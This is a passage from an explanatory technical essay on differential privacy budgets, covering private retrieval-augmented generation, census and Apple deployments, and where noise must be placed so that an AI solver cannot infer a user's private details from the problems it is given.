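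The second version uses the sparse vector technique to make the budget last longer. For each word, it runs a noisy test of whether the copies agree with a model given no documents. If they agree, it takes that model's word, and it uses budget on a private vote only when they don't. For example, the system should not need the private documents to write "Gatsby", because the title is already in the question.

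This allows longer answers at a total of about ε = 10, but the next question uses another 10. The method is also slow, because it runs the model once per group of documents for every word. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) reports an average of 259 seconds per answer, compared with about 8 for ordinary retrieval.

Operators can instead fix a total budget in advance and spread it over everything the model writes, but this leaves less for each word. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) tested one such system, PMixED, in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. PMixED blends the predictions of privately trained models with those of a public one. It kept at most 56 percent of the improvement the private training data could provide, and by a million tokens (words or pieces of words), it kept only 1 to 3 percent.

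Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's own method kept 98 percent throughout. They train 128 models on overlapping parts of the data and add noise only where the models disagree. Their guarantee limits what an observer can learn about which of the 128 parts is the real dataset. It is not differential privacy, and it does not stop the system from printing private text. The system printed a planted passage at about the same rate whether or not the model in use had memorised it.

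### Charging each document

In *Private-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply individual accounting to documents. Their system, MURAG, gives each document its own budget and deducts from it whenever the document's relevance to a question exceeds a fixed threshold. In their main tests, each budget allowed only one deduction, after which the system never used the document again.

With a total privacy budget of ε = 10 for 100 questions, MURAG usually did better than a model with no documents. A system that counted each answer separately against the budget needed a total ε of more than 1,000 to do as well. MURAG needs a smaller budget because unrelated questions use different documents. In two sets of general-knowledge questions, most documents were relevant to only one or two of the 100 questions.

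Popular documents soon use up their privacy budgets. Zhang calculates that if each question has a 1 percent chance of using a given document, the document has an even chance of lasting about 70 questions. If the chance is 25 percent, that falls to fewer than three. In the extreme case where a user keeps asking the same question, only the first answer may be good. The system can reuse that answer without using more of the budget, but this doesn't help with a new question about the same patient.

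On chains of related questions, only 17.6 percent of the documents MURAG retrieved were among the 50 most relevant, compared with 72 to 79 percent for unrelated questions. A second version uses part of the budget to choose a threshold for each question, which raised the figure for related questions to 40.7 percent. Allowing each document to be used five times also improved the results, but it multiplies the total ε by five.

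Wu and colleagues also tested an attack that uses 30 questions to find out whether a particular medical conversation is in the store. Against MURAG, the attack did about as well as guessing. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one attack on one store, and a guarantee of ε = 10 doesn't rule out a more successful attack.

### Paying once for a synthetic store

Operators can avoid both repeated charges to the budget and disappearing documents by using the whole budget before anyone asks a question. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that groups similar documents using noisy keyword counts. A language model then writes a new text for each group, and the method limits how much any one document can influence each word. Creating this synthetic store uses a total of ε = 10.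 Operators can then answer any number of questions from it, because post-processing differentially private output uses no more of the budget.

One test used made-up medical records about 100 fictitious diseases, so no model could know about the diseases in advance. Three models named the right disease 61 to 67 percent of the time using a synthetic store of records, compared with 85 to 87 percent using the original records. A system that spent part of its privacy budget on each answer failed completely once it had to spread a total of ε = 20 over 20 questions.

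The synthetic store loses rare facts. For one model, accuracy was 79 percent for diseases that appeared in more than 150 documents but under 1 percent for those in 30 or fewer. Mori and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a system that could reliably answer questions about a rare disease would reveal that someone in the original documents had it. Operators also have to refresh the synthetic store when the original documents change.

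The guarantee also has a weakness, because Mori and colleagues set δ at one in a thousand. A program could publish about ten documents in full from a store of 10,000 and still satisfy the guarantee. Their method doesn't do this, and in their tests it greatly reduced the number of patient names that leaked.

| | Budget per answer | Budget per document | One synthetic store |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the stated ε covers | One answer | All answers, for any one document | All answers, without limit |
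| What happens with heavy use | The total keeps growing until the operators stop | Popular documents disappear | Nothing changes |
| What it gives up | A low total over many questions | Repeated use of the same documents | Rare facts and recent changes |

All three guarantees fail if the system shows readers the original documents as its sources. Zhang notes that displaying a real document with certainty requires δ = 1, which provides no protection. The budget covers only the outputs the operators have counted.

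### The census budget

Operators can also raise a budget when the results are too noisy. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau first published trial data with a total ε of 12.2 for the tables that states use to draw voting districts. Data users wanted more accuracy, and in June 2021 the Bureau settled on 19.61, with 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for housing units. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* describes such a budget as a way for policymakers to treat privacy loss as a resource.

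An ε of 17.14 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 28 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak. The new method still held up well against the Bureau's own reconstruction attack, which extracted far less than the limit allows. The Bureau divided its budget among many tables and levels of geography, and ε describes the worst case, in which an attacker makes the best possible use of every published figure. A better attack could therefore learn more without violating the guarantee. The Bureau also set separate budgets for later tables from the same census, so 19.61 is not the total for everything it published.

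### A budget for web browsers

In 2019, Google proposed a privacy budget for web browsers to limit fingerprinting, in which websites recognise a visitor by combining details such as screen size, time zone and installed fonts. Chrome would estimate how much identifying information each site had collected and block further requests once the site reached a limit.

Developers of two rival browsers, Brave and Firefox, objected. One difficulty was deciding how much of the budget each detail should use. A time zone shared by millions of people reveals little, while an unusual font might identify one visitor almost by itself, and how much each detail reveals depends on the information the site already has. Sites could also break unpredictably, for example if an advertisement used up the budget before the page had loaded a feature it needed.

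Blocking requests could also help to identify people. If the amount of budget a detail uses depends on how unusual the visitor's value is, a site can learn something from when the browser starts refusing requests. Some query auditors were unsafe for the same reason. Limiting the number of exact answers also does not guarantee differential privacy, because no noise is added to them. Google never enforced the budget in Chrome, and in October 2025 it dropped most of Privacy Sandbox, the wider programme that included the proposal.

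### Budgets that reset

Apple's system shows what happens when operators refill the budget. Since 2016, Apple has used differential privacy to collect data from users who opt in. Their devices add noise to the data before sending it, so the privacy guarantee is meant to hold even against Apple.

Apple did not initially say how much privacy loss it allowed. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out by examining the software and watching it run. Each report had a privacy loss, ε, of 1 or 2. In one day, a Mac could send two new words at 2 each, plus one emoji, ten links to content inside apps and one search report at 1 each, for a total of 16. The allowance reset every day with no lifetime limit, so the total could reach 480 after 30 days and 5,840 after a year.

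These totals are upper limits, and Apple probably could not have learned that much. The Mac recorded a new word only if the user had not typed it before, so Apple could not average daily reports of the same word. Apple also said that the reports carried no identifiers, which makes it harder to combine one person's reports, and that it periodically deleted them from its servers. But people then have to trust Apple to handle the reports as promised, and the system was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

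Tang and colleagues called on Apple to publish its settings, give users a choice and set sensible limits per day and over a device's lifetime. Apple later published some figures, including an ε of 4 for emoji reports, with at most one report a day. MacStories reports that Apple has since also used differential privacy to improve Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, with data from people who have agreed to share device analytics.

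A privacy budget that resets each day does not hide a habit. Suppose a device answers the same yes-or-no question about its owner every day, using randomised response at ε = 1 with new noise each time. Each answer has about a 73 percent chance of being true. If the truth stays the same for 31 days, anyone who can link the answers can take the majority and be right more than 99 percent of the time, even though the device never exceeded its daily budget.

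The losses add up because the observer still has the earlier answers. If the observer actually deleted them at each reset, the losses would not carry over, but the guarantee would then depend on the deletion as well as the noise. With a solver that remembers past problems or trains on them, the losses continue to add up.

A gateway that gave each poser a new budget of ε = 1 every week would allow a total ε of 52 in a year. To keep the total at 1 over 50 years of weekly problems, it would have to limit each week's budget to about 0.0037, even with the 2022 filter and δ = 10⁻⁶. Protecting a single count at that level requires Laplace noise with a scale of about 270.

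## Where the privacy mechanism must sit to limit the solver

A privacy budget does not limit what the solver can infer from a request if noise is added only after the solver has read it, even if the budget is small, correctly added up and strictly enforced. Suppose a poser asks for a weekly schedule that leaves three mornings free for dialysis. The solver writes the schedule, and a program then adds noise to it before anyone else sees it. Other people may learn almost nothing about the poser's health, but the solver has already read about the dialysis in the request.

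Where noise is added matters as much as how much is added. A privacy budget limits what an observer can infer about protected data only if everything the observer receives about that data has passed through the privacy mechanism and been counted against the budget.

### A test for any position

Let *x* be the protected data, and let *M*(*x*) be everything the solver receives that depends on it. The solver computes any conclusion from *M*(*x*) and other information it has. This is post-processing, so if *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the conclusion is too.

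Now suppose the solver reads the raw problem. The solver receives *x* with probability 1 if the data is *x*, and with probability 0 if it is some other version, *x*′. The definition would then require

1 ≤ *e*^ε × 0 + δ,

which no finite ε can satisfy unless δ = 1, and δ = 1 allows anything. Nothing that happens later can repair this. If a program adds noise to the solver's reply, the solver has seen both the problem and the reply, and that pair still contains *x*.

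The same reasoning applies to partial leaks. If the solver receives a protected summary and one exact fact that differs between *x* and *x*′, the total privacy loss is unbounded.

A solver that fails this test may still infer little in practice, but the budget gives no reason to expect that. The table applies the test to five places where designers could put the mechanism.

| Position | Protects posers from | Who must be trusted | Does it limit the solver? |
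|---|---|---|---|
| The poser's device | Everyone who receives the message | The device and its software | Yes |
| A gateway that pools many posers | The solver and anyone who sees its work | The gateway | Yes, for whatever goes through the gateway |
| Between one session and the solver's lasting memory | Later users, intruders and later sessions of the solver | Whoever runs the session, erases it and updates the memory | Only from one session to the next |
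| The solver's answers | People who read the answers | The solver and its operator | No |
| Published usage statistics | People who read the statistics | Usually the operator that collects the logs | No |

### On the poser's device

In the **local model** of differential privacy, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, as Apple's system does. In the **central model**, a trusted operator collects the raw data and adds noise only to what it releases. *Pan-Private Uniformity Testing* (Amin, Joseph and Mao, 2019) treats the two models as suited to different levels of trust in the operator. Someone who doesn't trust the operator at all needs the local model.

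The local model is much less accurate than the central model, because everyone's noise goes into the result. Suppose a million people each hold one secret bit and an operator wants the total at ε = 1. Laplace noise in the central model gives a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with about 960 if each device uses randomised response.

That may be acceptable for a count, but a solver usually has to work on one person's problem. Suppose a poser's problem is equally likely to be any of *k* possibilities, and the device protects the whole problem at ε with δ = 0. Pick one of the *k* problems as a reference. When problem *i* is the real one, the solver's chance of guessing *i* is at most *e*^ε times its chance of guessing *i* when the reference problem is real. The chances of all the guesses under the reference problem add up to at most 1, so the solver's average success rate is at most

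*e*^ε / *k*.

With 1,000 possible problems and ε = 1, the solver identifies the right one at most 0.27 percent of the time. A 50 percent chance would require an ε of at least 6.2. The limit matters less if many of the problems have the same solution, but a poser with an unusual problem would nearly always get an answer to a different problem.

Designers can avoid this by protecting smaller units. The method in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) randomises a message one character at a time. In tests on emails and clinical notes, language models reconstructed sensitive personal details about as rarely as they did random words, but recovered non-sensitive words much more often. This keeps the message usable, but a word that identifies nobody, such as "dialysis", can still reveal the poser's secret. The formal guarantee also weakens as messages get longer.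 By group privacy, a guarantee of ε per character becomes 500ε for a 500-character message.

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, argue that language has no natural unit to protect. Protecting a whole conversation takes so much noise that the reply becomes useless, while protecting single words lets the context reveal them. In their example, a device replaces a medicine's name with that of a similar drug. The solver can't be sure which drug the poser takes, but it can still guess the illness.

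Ganesh and colleagues also examined 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts and found that none used differential privacy. Nearly half relied on running the language model on the user's own equipment. This protects the user from the company that would otherwise run the model, but it does not limit what the model can infer, because the model still receives the raw problem.

Encryption has a similar limitation. With homomorphic encryption, a server can run a model on encrypted text and return an encrypted reply that only the poser can read. Ganesh and colleagues consider this far too slow for large models, mainly because neural networks include steps other than simple addition and multiplication. But even a fast version would protect the poser only from whoever runs the server. The decrypted reply is the same one the model would have given to the unencrypted text, so it can still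 depend on anything the text implies about the poser.

### At a gateway that serves many posers

A trusted gateway can use the central model, with the solver in the role of the public. The gateway reads the raw problems, and the solver receives only what the gateway releases.

Moving the noise from the device to the gateway helps only if the gateway pools people's problems. If it still sends the solver a separate version of each problem, the same limit of *e*^ε/*k* applies. If 10,000 people submit household budgets, for example, the gateway can give the solver noisy statistics about the whole group and ask for a general budgeting method. Each person's device can then apply the method to the real figures. The solver never sees those figures, so this last step reveals nothing more to it, provided nobody sends the results back.

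Pooling works for problems that many people share, but it cannot reveal to the solver a difficulty that only one person has, because differential privacy requires the output to be nearly as likely without that person's data.

The gateway can also let a question through while protecting the background information behind it. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gateway for AI assistants that remember facts about their users. In its example, a meal-planning app keeps asking a user's assistant for advice. The app cannot read the assistant's memory, but if the assistant keeps suggesting meals that are good for blood sugar, the app can infer that the user has diabetes.

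In their design, the language model that writes the replies never sees the memory either. The gateway handles each request as follows:

1. It uses the app's question to decide which parts of the memory to read, such as food or finance.
2. It scores a fixed, public list of instructions, such as "give blood-sugar-conscious advice" or a generic one, by how well each fits the memories.
3. It chooses an instruction at random, favouring those with high scores.
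4. It charges the cost to every protected fact that those memories could reveal. A note about paying for insulin, for instance, could point to both diabetes and debt.
5. It gives the language model the question, the chosen instruction and the earlier exchanges.

If any of those facts has too little budget left, the gateway skips the random choice and uses the generic instruction, which costs nothing.

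The probability of choosing an instruction *v* is proportional to

*e*^(ε*u*(*v*)/(2Δ)),

where *u*(*v*) is its score and Δ is the most that changing the protected memories could alter any score. Suppose there are two instructions, the better one scores 1 and the other 0, and Δ = 1. At ε = 2/3, the gateway picks the better one only 58 percent of the time. If the user's memories reversed the scores, it would pick the same instruction 42 percent of the time. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 1.4, within the limit of 1.95.

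Kim and colleagues tested the gateway on pairs of memories that differed only in one protected fact, with a total budget of ε = 2 and 16 questions. They trained a classifier to tell the resulting conversations apart and measured how often it ranked a conversation with the fact above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. With one of the language models, the classifier scored 0.84 when the model read the raw memories and 0.49 when it went through the gateway. On a scale from 0 to 1, personalisation scored 0.51 with the gateway, 0.52 with raw memories and 0.43 with generic instructions.

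They then removed the safeguards one at a time. When the gateway always chose the instruction with the highest score, the classifier's result rose to 0.75. The model still saw no raw memories, but a deterministic choice can have probability 1 with one memory and 0 with another, so ε is infinite. When the gateway also revealed its highest internal score, the classifier reached 0.98 using that score alone. A gateway therefore protects the secret only if every output is either suitably randomized or independent of the secret.

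The guarantee treats the question as public. That is reasonable when an app writes the questions and the secrets are in the user's memory. But someone posing a problem may put the secret in the problem itself, where this gateway would not protect it. The operators must also list every memory that could reveal a protected fact, because the guarantee does not cover any they miss.

Users have to trust the gateway with all their raw data. Amin and colleagues mention subpoenas, new owners and operators who find new uses for the data as risks of any system that keeps raw records. An AI gateway would add another risk if it needed a powerful language model to rewrite problems, because that model would read the raw data and could make the same inferences the gateway was meant to keep the solver from making.

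### Between one session and the next

The solver must read some problems in full to answer them, but designers can still limit what it keeps. Suppose it loses its working memory after answering, and only a protected update reaches its lasting memory or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anything it can infer about the problem from its memory or weights in a later session is then post-processing of that update.

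The training method of Zhao and colleagues adds noise to every update of the weights. Each time the training program selects a problem, the model reads it in full and writes several answers, which another program checks against the correct one. The training program adds noise only after that, when it combines the results from a whole batch of problems. The privacy guarantee covers the finished weights, but while the model is working on a problem, nothing limits what it can infer about the person who wrote it.

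The noise had little effect on accuracy in some tests. Adding enough to lower ε from 8 to 1 reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems by at most 1.2 percentage points. But on a set of common-sense questions, private training at ε = 8 produced only 45 percent of the improvement that ordinary training did.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani object that private training protects against someone who holds the weights, although most users of a commercial model see only its replies. That may be more protection than an ordinary company needs, but it is the right amount for limiting a solver, because the solver runs on those weights.

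This arrangement would prevent the subtraction in the flatmates example, because on Thursday the solver would not have Monday's exact household income of $15,000. But the poser would have to leave Monday's conversation out of Thursday's request, and many people want it included. *MemPrivacy* (2026) notes that users give sensitive facts to cloud-based models and expect the system to remember and reuse them.

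Computer scientists studied protected memory before language models existed. A **pan-private** algorithm reads raw data one item at a time, deletes each item after using it, and keeps both its internal memory and its final output differentially private. In *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues introduced the idea to protect people from later misuse of their data. They cite the urine samples that Major League Baseball collected for a statistical study of drug use. Criminal investigators later used the samples, breaching the privacy of 104 players who had tested positive.

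One of their algorithms estimates what fraction of a large population has used a service, without storing a list of users. It picks a random sample of the population and gives each person in it one bit, set by a fair coin. Whenever that person uses the service, the algorithm draws the bit again, this time with a probability of ½ + ε/4 of being 1. Repeated visits change nothing, because the new bit always has the same probability. If θ is the final share of 1s, the estimated fraction of users is

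4(θ − ½)/ε,

plus a little noise. At ε = 0.4, each user's bit is 1 with a probability of 60 percent instead of 50. If 53 percent of the bits are 1, about 30 percent of the population has used the service. Someone who opens the memory once and also sees the published estimate learns at most 2ε about any person, however often that person visited.

The proof assumes that the algorithm reads an item, updates its memory and discards the item in a single step that the intruder cannot watch. Dwork and colleagues write that without some assumption of this kind, "privacy is impossible". A solver does the reading itself, so it sees what the proof assumes an intruder cannot. Pan-privacy therefore protects a poser from the solver's future sessions but not from the current one. Amin and colleagues recommend it for people who trust the operator today but worry about the future.

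Privacy is harder to protect when a solver consults its memory in every session, because someone who looks at the memory just before and just after Ann's data arrives can isolate the data's effect. Each update must then contain enough noise to hide her data by itself. Amin and colleagues proved that, when δ = 0, protection against several such looks is equivalent to a form of the local model, with the same loss of accuracy. A single look is easier to protect against because, as *Connecting Robust Shuffle Privacy and Pan-Privacy* (2020) explains, once the memory protects Ann's data, post-processing extends that protection to later views of the memory.

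Private training avoids the extra noise by combining many problems before it changes the weights. The training program adds noise to the whole batch before the solver sees the weights, so the unprotected updates must be held somewhere trusted until then. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that even a little secret storage would make many problems easier, but they avoid relying on it because a court could demand its contents.

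### On answers and usage statistics

**Private prediction** adds noise to a model's answers without changing how the model is trained. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. The operators divide the training data into parts and train a separate model on each, with no privacy protection. The models then answer questions by a noisy vote, much like the copies in Koga and colleagues' document system. One person's record can affect only one model, and so only one vote.

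This protects people in the training data from users but not from the models, each of which has trained on raw records. If those models are the solver, the budget does not limit what they can infer.

Private training uses its privacy budget while producing the weights, and the model can then answer any number of questions without using more. Private prediction uses some of its budget for every answer. Chadha and colleagues tested four private prediction systems and found that they leaked much more when an attacker could choose the questions, which in these tests meant asking the same one repeatedly.

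Privacy mechanisms for usage statistics sit even further from the solver and don't limit what it can infer from a problem it has already read. A company might publish noisy counts of how many people ask its AI system about health, law or money. Readers of the counts then learn little about any one user, but the company still has the logs. If each device adds noise to its data before sending it, users don't have to trust the company with the counts. *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics* (2025) also protects users from someone who later inspects the device, such as the next person to use a library computer.

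The same noisy counts would limit what a solver could infer if it received nothing else. A gateway can run identical code to a program that publishes statistics, so whether the privacy budget applies to the solver depends only on whether the solver can access the raw data.

### Protecting askers from one another

Some research aims to protect the person who asks. In *The Privacy of the Analyst and The Power of the State*, Dwork, Naor and Vadhan (2012) considered analysts who want to keep their questions secret from rivals who use the same database. Adding separate noise to each answer stops working when there are too many queries, so the best private databases keep track of earlier ones. One analyst's answers then depend on another's questions and can expose them.

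A published summary can leak in the same way. No private summary can answer every possible question well, but one built for a particular set of questions will usually answer those accurately. A reader who finds a question it answers badly can therefore infer that probably nobody asked that question.

Their solution has two layers. An inner program answers everyone's queries with differential privacy for the people in the database. Each analyst then gets a separate outer program, which sees only the inner program's answers and hides small differences between them that could reveal what other analysts asked. The second layer reduces accuracy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error in a proportion grows from 1/√*n* to 1/*n*^(1/4). For a million records, that is an increase from 0.1 to about 3 percentage points.

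This protects many analysts from one curious analyst, but Dwork and colleagues left open what happens when several analysts pool their answers. *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation* (Hsu, Roth and Ullman, 2013) addresses this collusion and treats the choice of answers as a game between a player who picks data and a player who picks queries. In both designs, the program that answers receives every question in full. Dwork and colleagues contrast this with private information retrieval, which hides a user's query from the database itself.

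In *Private Everlasting Prediction*, Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) describe a predictor that is closer to a solver that learns from its posers. It starts with a set of labelled examples and then classifies an unlimited series of new cases. They proved that a predictor relying only on its original examples needs as many of them as a private learner that publishes its whole model, which is impossible for some simple tasks. Their predictor therefore also learns from the cases people ask about.

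In the privacy test, an attacker chooses two versions of one case, and the predictor receives one of them. The attacker may choose all the other cases and see their answers, but not the answer to the case that differs. The predictor passes if the attacker can barely tell which version the predictor received. The withheld answer is for the person who asked, and it must depend on the case to be useful.

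The predictor collects the cases in raw form, labels them, and uses them to train the models for the next round. Naor and colleagues count it as an advantage that the predictor may memorise its data, since nobody outside ever sees the model. The later definition in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) also concerns only what an attacker outside the predictor can see, so these guarantees do not limit what the predictor itself can learn.

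### Ways around a gateway

A gateway on the poser's side of the solver passes the test only if no other route carries information. Kim and colleagues require that every signal an observer can see, including a switch to the generic instruction, depend only on public facts and earlier releases, unless the gateway has randomised the signal and counted it against the privacy budget. A gateway that protected only the text of each problem could leave at least four signals unprotected.

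A poser's feedback can reveal what the gateway removed from the original request. For example, a poser who rejects a schedule because it clashes with dialysis reveals the dialysis. Even a plain "yes" or "no" can leak information, and it has no finite ε if it depends on the secret and reaches the solver unchanged. The gateway could pass the answer on by randomised response, which at ε = 1 makes about one reply in four false. It could also withhold the feedback and let the poser choose among several solutions in private. Replies to the solver's follow-up questions need the same treatment, and the solver may have chosen those questions to learn as much as possible.

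When a poser resubmits a problem, the gateway can send the same noisy version again, so that the solver can't reduce the noise by averaging different versions. The solver can still infer that the first answer was unsatisfactory, so the decision to retry is another piece of feedback.

A poser who asks for help only on the mornings after hospital appointments reveals a pattern through the timing of the requests alone. The gateway may also take longer to process some kinds of private data, so its delays could reveal information too. The gateway could hide both by sending one problem at a fixed time each day and inventing one when the poser has nothing to ask. The invented problems would have to look like real ones, and urgent requests would have to wait.

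Ganesh and colleagues recommend separate AI services for uses with very different privacy needs, such as health care, so that each can have suitable safeguards. But choosing the health service itself suggests that the poser has a medical concern, however the gateway changes the problem's wording. To hide the topic, the gateway would have to choose it at random from a public list that is the same for everyone, and count that choice against the poser's privacy budget as well.

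## A worked budget for choosing which problems to pose

Noise that hardly matters in a count can ruin a poser's problem, just as it can ruin a seller's choice of price. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the example of a seller with three potential buyers, who will pay at most $1.00, $1.01 and $3.01. The best price is $3.01, but if the seller adds a little noise to the third buyer's limit and charges $3.02, nobody buys.

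A gateway can instead leave the wording alone and randomise which problem it sends. Suppose a public menu lists 100 problems, all written without anyone's private data. Only the choice of problem then reveals anything about the poser, and the gateway can count that choice against a privacy budget. The menu is invented for illustration, as are the 200 choices and 10,000 voters in the calculations that follow.

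### One poser with a private need

The simplest way to randomise a choice is randomised response, which flips coins to decide whether a person answers truthfully. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) traces it to a 1965 survey method by Warner. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People with a sensitive trait say "yes" three quarters of the time, and people without it one quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

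This works well for surveys. If 300 of 1,000 people have the trait, the researcher can expect 400 "yes" answers, 225 from people with the trait and 175 from people without it. The researcher can work back from 400 to 300, although any one "yes" proves little.

With a menu of 100 problems, the gateway sends the true one with probability

*e*^ε / (*e*^ε + 99)

and each of the others with probability 1/(*e*^ε + 99). It is therefore *e*^ε times as likely to send a problem that is the poser's true one as a problem that is not, which is the most the guarantee allows. The table shows what this means for someone who poses 200 problems, with the total ε under basic composition.

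| ε per problem | Chance of sending the true problem | True problems sent out of 200, on average | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05% | 2.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 5.3 | 200 |
| 5 | 60% | 120 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 97% | 194 | 1,600 |

A total budget of 10 leaves ε = 0.05 for each problem. The gateway then sends the right problem 1.05 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if it picked at random. At ε = 5 per problem, the poser gets useful help more than half the time, but the total budget rises to 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection.

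If all 100 problems are equally likely beforehand, the solver's best guess about what the poser needs is the problem it received. The chance that the poser gets the right help therefore equals the chance that the solver guesses the poser's need correctly, so raising one raises the other.

A cleverer method of randomising would not help, because the general limit of *e*^ε/*k* from the previous section is also about 1.05 percent here. Better accounting helps only slightly. If the operators accept δ = 10⁻⁶, the tighter advanced composition formula allows an ε of about 0.116 per problem, which raises the success rate to 1.12 percent. An exact calculation for this mechanism would allow more, but still less than ε = 1 per problem, so the rate would stay below 2.7 percent.

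In *Personalized Social Recommendations*, Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011) found a similar obstacle in social networks. They studied systems that suggest a contact or product to one user based on links between other people. If a user has only one friend, recommending what that friend buys exposes the friend's shopping. They proved limits on how accurate such suggestions can be when the system protects each link, and tested two private methods on real networks. Good private recommendations were possible only for a small share of users or with a lenient ε. When the system scored candidates by the number of shared contacts, only well-connected users could get accurate suggestions.

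If the menu is short and public, a poser can hide their choice without using any privacy budget by having the solver work through all 100 problems and reading the one useful answer in private. The solver then learns nothing from the choice, but it does 100 times as much work. This is like downloading a whole database to hide which entry one wants, and it becomes impractical when the menu is long or each problem takes a lot of work to solve.

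### Ten thousand people choosing together

Now suppose 10,000 people each vote for one problem on the menu, and the gateway sends the solver a single problem for all of them. The solver needs only a winner, so the gateway doesn't have to publish a noisy vote count for every problem.

McSherry and Talwar introduced the **exponential mechanism** for this in 2007. It gives every option a chance of winning that falls steeply with its distance from the top. Ted's *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism* explains it with a poll for the best science-fiction book. The leading book has 50 votes, two others have 49, and one has 47. If the organisers always announced the leader, one extra vote for a book with 49 would create a tie and raise that book's chance from zero to a half, which no finite ε allows when δ = 0. With *e*^ε = 2, the mechanism instead halves a book's chance for each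 vote it is behind the leader, so a book with 49 votes is half as likely to win as the leader and the book with 47 is an eighth as likely.

That version hides whether someone took part. To hide how each person voted, the gateway gives a problem with *s* votes a weight of

*e*^(ε*s*/2)

and picks each problem with a probability proportional to its weight. The gateway that chose instructions for AI assistants in the previous section used the same rule. If Ann switches her vote, one problem loses a vote and another gains one, so each weight changes by a factor of at most *e*^(ε/2). The sum of all the weights also changes by at most that factor. A problem's probability is its weight divided by the sum, so it changes by a factor of at most *e*^ε.

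If we promise only to hide whether Ann voted, we can drop the 2 and get more accurate results. But changing a vote is equivalent to removing one ballot and adding another, so the guarantee for how she voted would weaken to 2ε.

The mechanism can pick a problem that is not the most popular, but it rarely picks an unpopular one. A problem that is *g* votes behind the leader has a weight *e*^(−ε*g*/2) times the leader's. There are fewer than 100 such problems, so the chance of picking any problem at least *g* votes behind is at most 100*e*^(−ε*g*/2). Setting this to 5 percent gives

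*g* = (2/ε) ln(100/0.05).

At ε = 0.05, the chosen problem is within about 304 votes (40 × 7.6) of the top at least 95 percent of the time.

Whether 304 votes is a small gap depends on how the votes are distributed. With 10,000 votes and 100 problems, the average problem gets 100 votes. If one problem leads and the other 99 split the remaining votes equally, the leader's chance of winning is as follows.

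| Votes for the leader | Chance that the mechanism picks it |
|---|---|
| 200 | 11% |
| 300 | 61% |
| 400 | 95% |
| 500 | 99.6% |

A problem that 4 percent of the voters want will therefore nearly always win if no other comes close. If two problems are almost tied, the mechanism may pick the slightly less popular one, but nearly as many people want it.

At 0.05 per choice, a total of 10 again covers 200 choices. With that budget, the lone poser got the right problem about twice, hardly more than chance would give. The group's 200 choices are nearly always close to the most popular problem, if some problems clearly stand out. Each person has as little influence on the choice as before, but the group does better because hundreds of small influences in the same direction add up.

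The same rule fails for a small group. If 30 people all voted for the same problem, the gateway would pick it only 2.1 percent of the time, and it would take about 302 unanimous voters to reach 95 percent. A budget of this size suits problems that hundreds of people share, but no mechanism can use it to get one person's exact problem solved.

A total ε of 10 is still a weak promise, but repeated uses of the exponential mechanism lose less privacy than the general rules assume. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) analyses this saving in detail. Ted gives the privacy loss of each use in zero-concentrated differential privacy as ρ = ε²/8, a quarter of the usual figure. The 200 choices then have a total ρ of 0.0625, which converts to a total ε of about 1.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and allows the odds to change by a factor of about 7. If the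 gateway asked a different 10,000 people each time, nobody would vote more than once, and each person's total ε would be 0.05.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The group's result depends on a public menu. If posers could add their own problems, an unusual entry might reveal its author before anyone voted. Apple has used a similar arrangement to learn what people write about in their emails without collecting the emails. It generates artificial messages on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, without looking at anyone's email. It sends numerical summaries of these messages to the devices of users who opt in, and each device reports, with noise, which one is closest to a sample of its owner's recent emails. Apple learns which messages the devices report most often and can write variations on them for the next round.

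A long menu need not spoil the result for a group. With 10,000 problems, the 95 percent gap at ε = 0.05 rises from 304 votes to 488, and with a million it rises to 672. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Selection* (Steinke and Ullman, 2017) proves that for any differentially private method, the number of people needed must grow at least with the logarithm of the number of options. A long menu is much worse for a lone poser. With a million problems, even ε = 5 gives the right one only about 0.015 percent of the time.

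But even a very long menu may leave out what someone needs. Apple also looks for popular requests for Genmoji, the custom emoji that users describe in words. It sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it. This protects anyone with an unusual request, but it also keeps Apple from learning about the request and improving its system to handle it.

The problem text must also contain no private details. "Plan a budget for a household with irregular income" can go on the menu, but posers then have to apply the solver's method to their own rent and wages without sharing those figures with it, as with the pooled household budgets in the previous section.

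Instead of having one vote each, people could be allowed to support as many problems as they liked, at most once each. A change to one person's ballot would still change each problem's score by at most 1, so the same weights would be safe. Noisy counts would be less accurate here, because their noise has to grow with the number of problems one person can support. But the exponential mechanism requires the gateway to see the raw votes. *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements* (2020) reports that when people may support any number of *D* options, a trusted gateway needs a number of voters that grows with log *D*, while randomising on each device needs at least about *D* log *D* voters.

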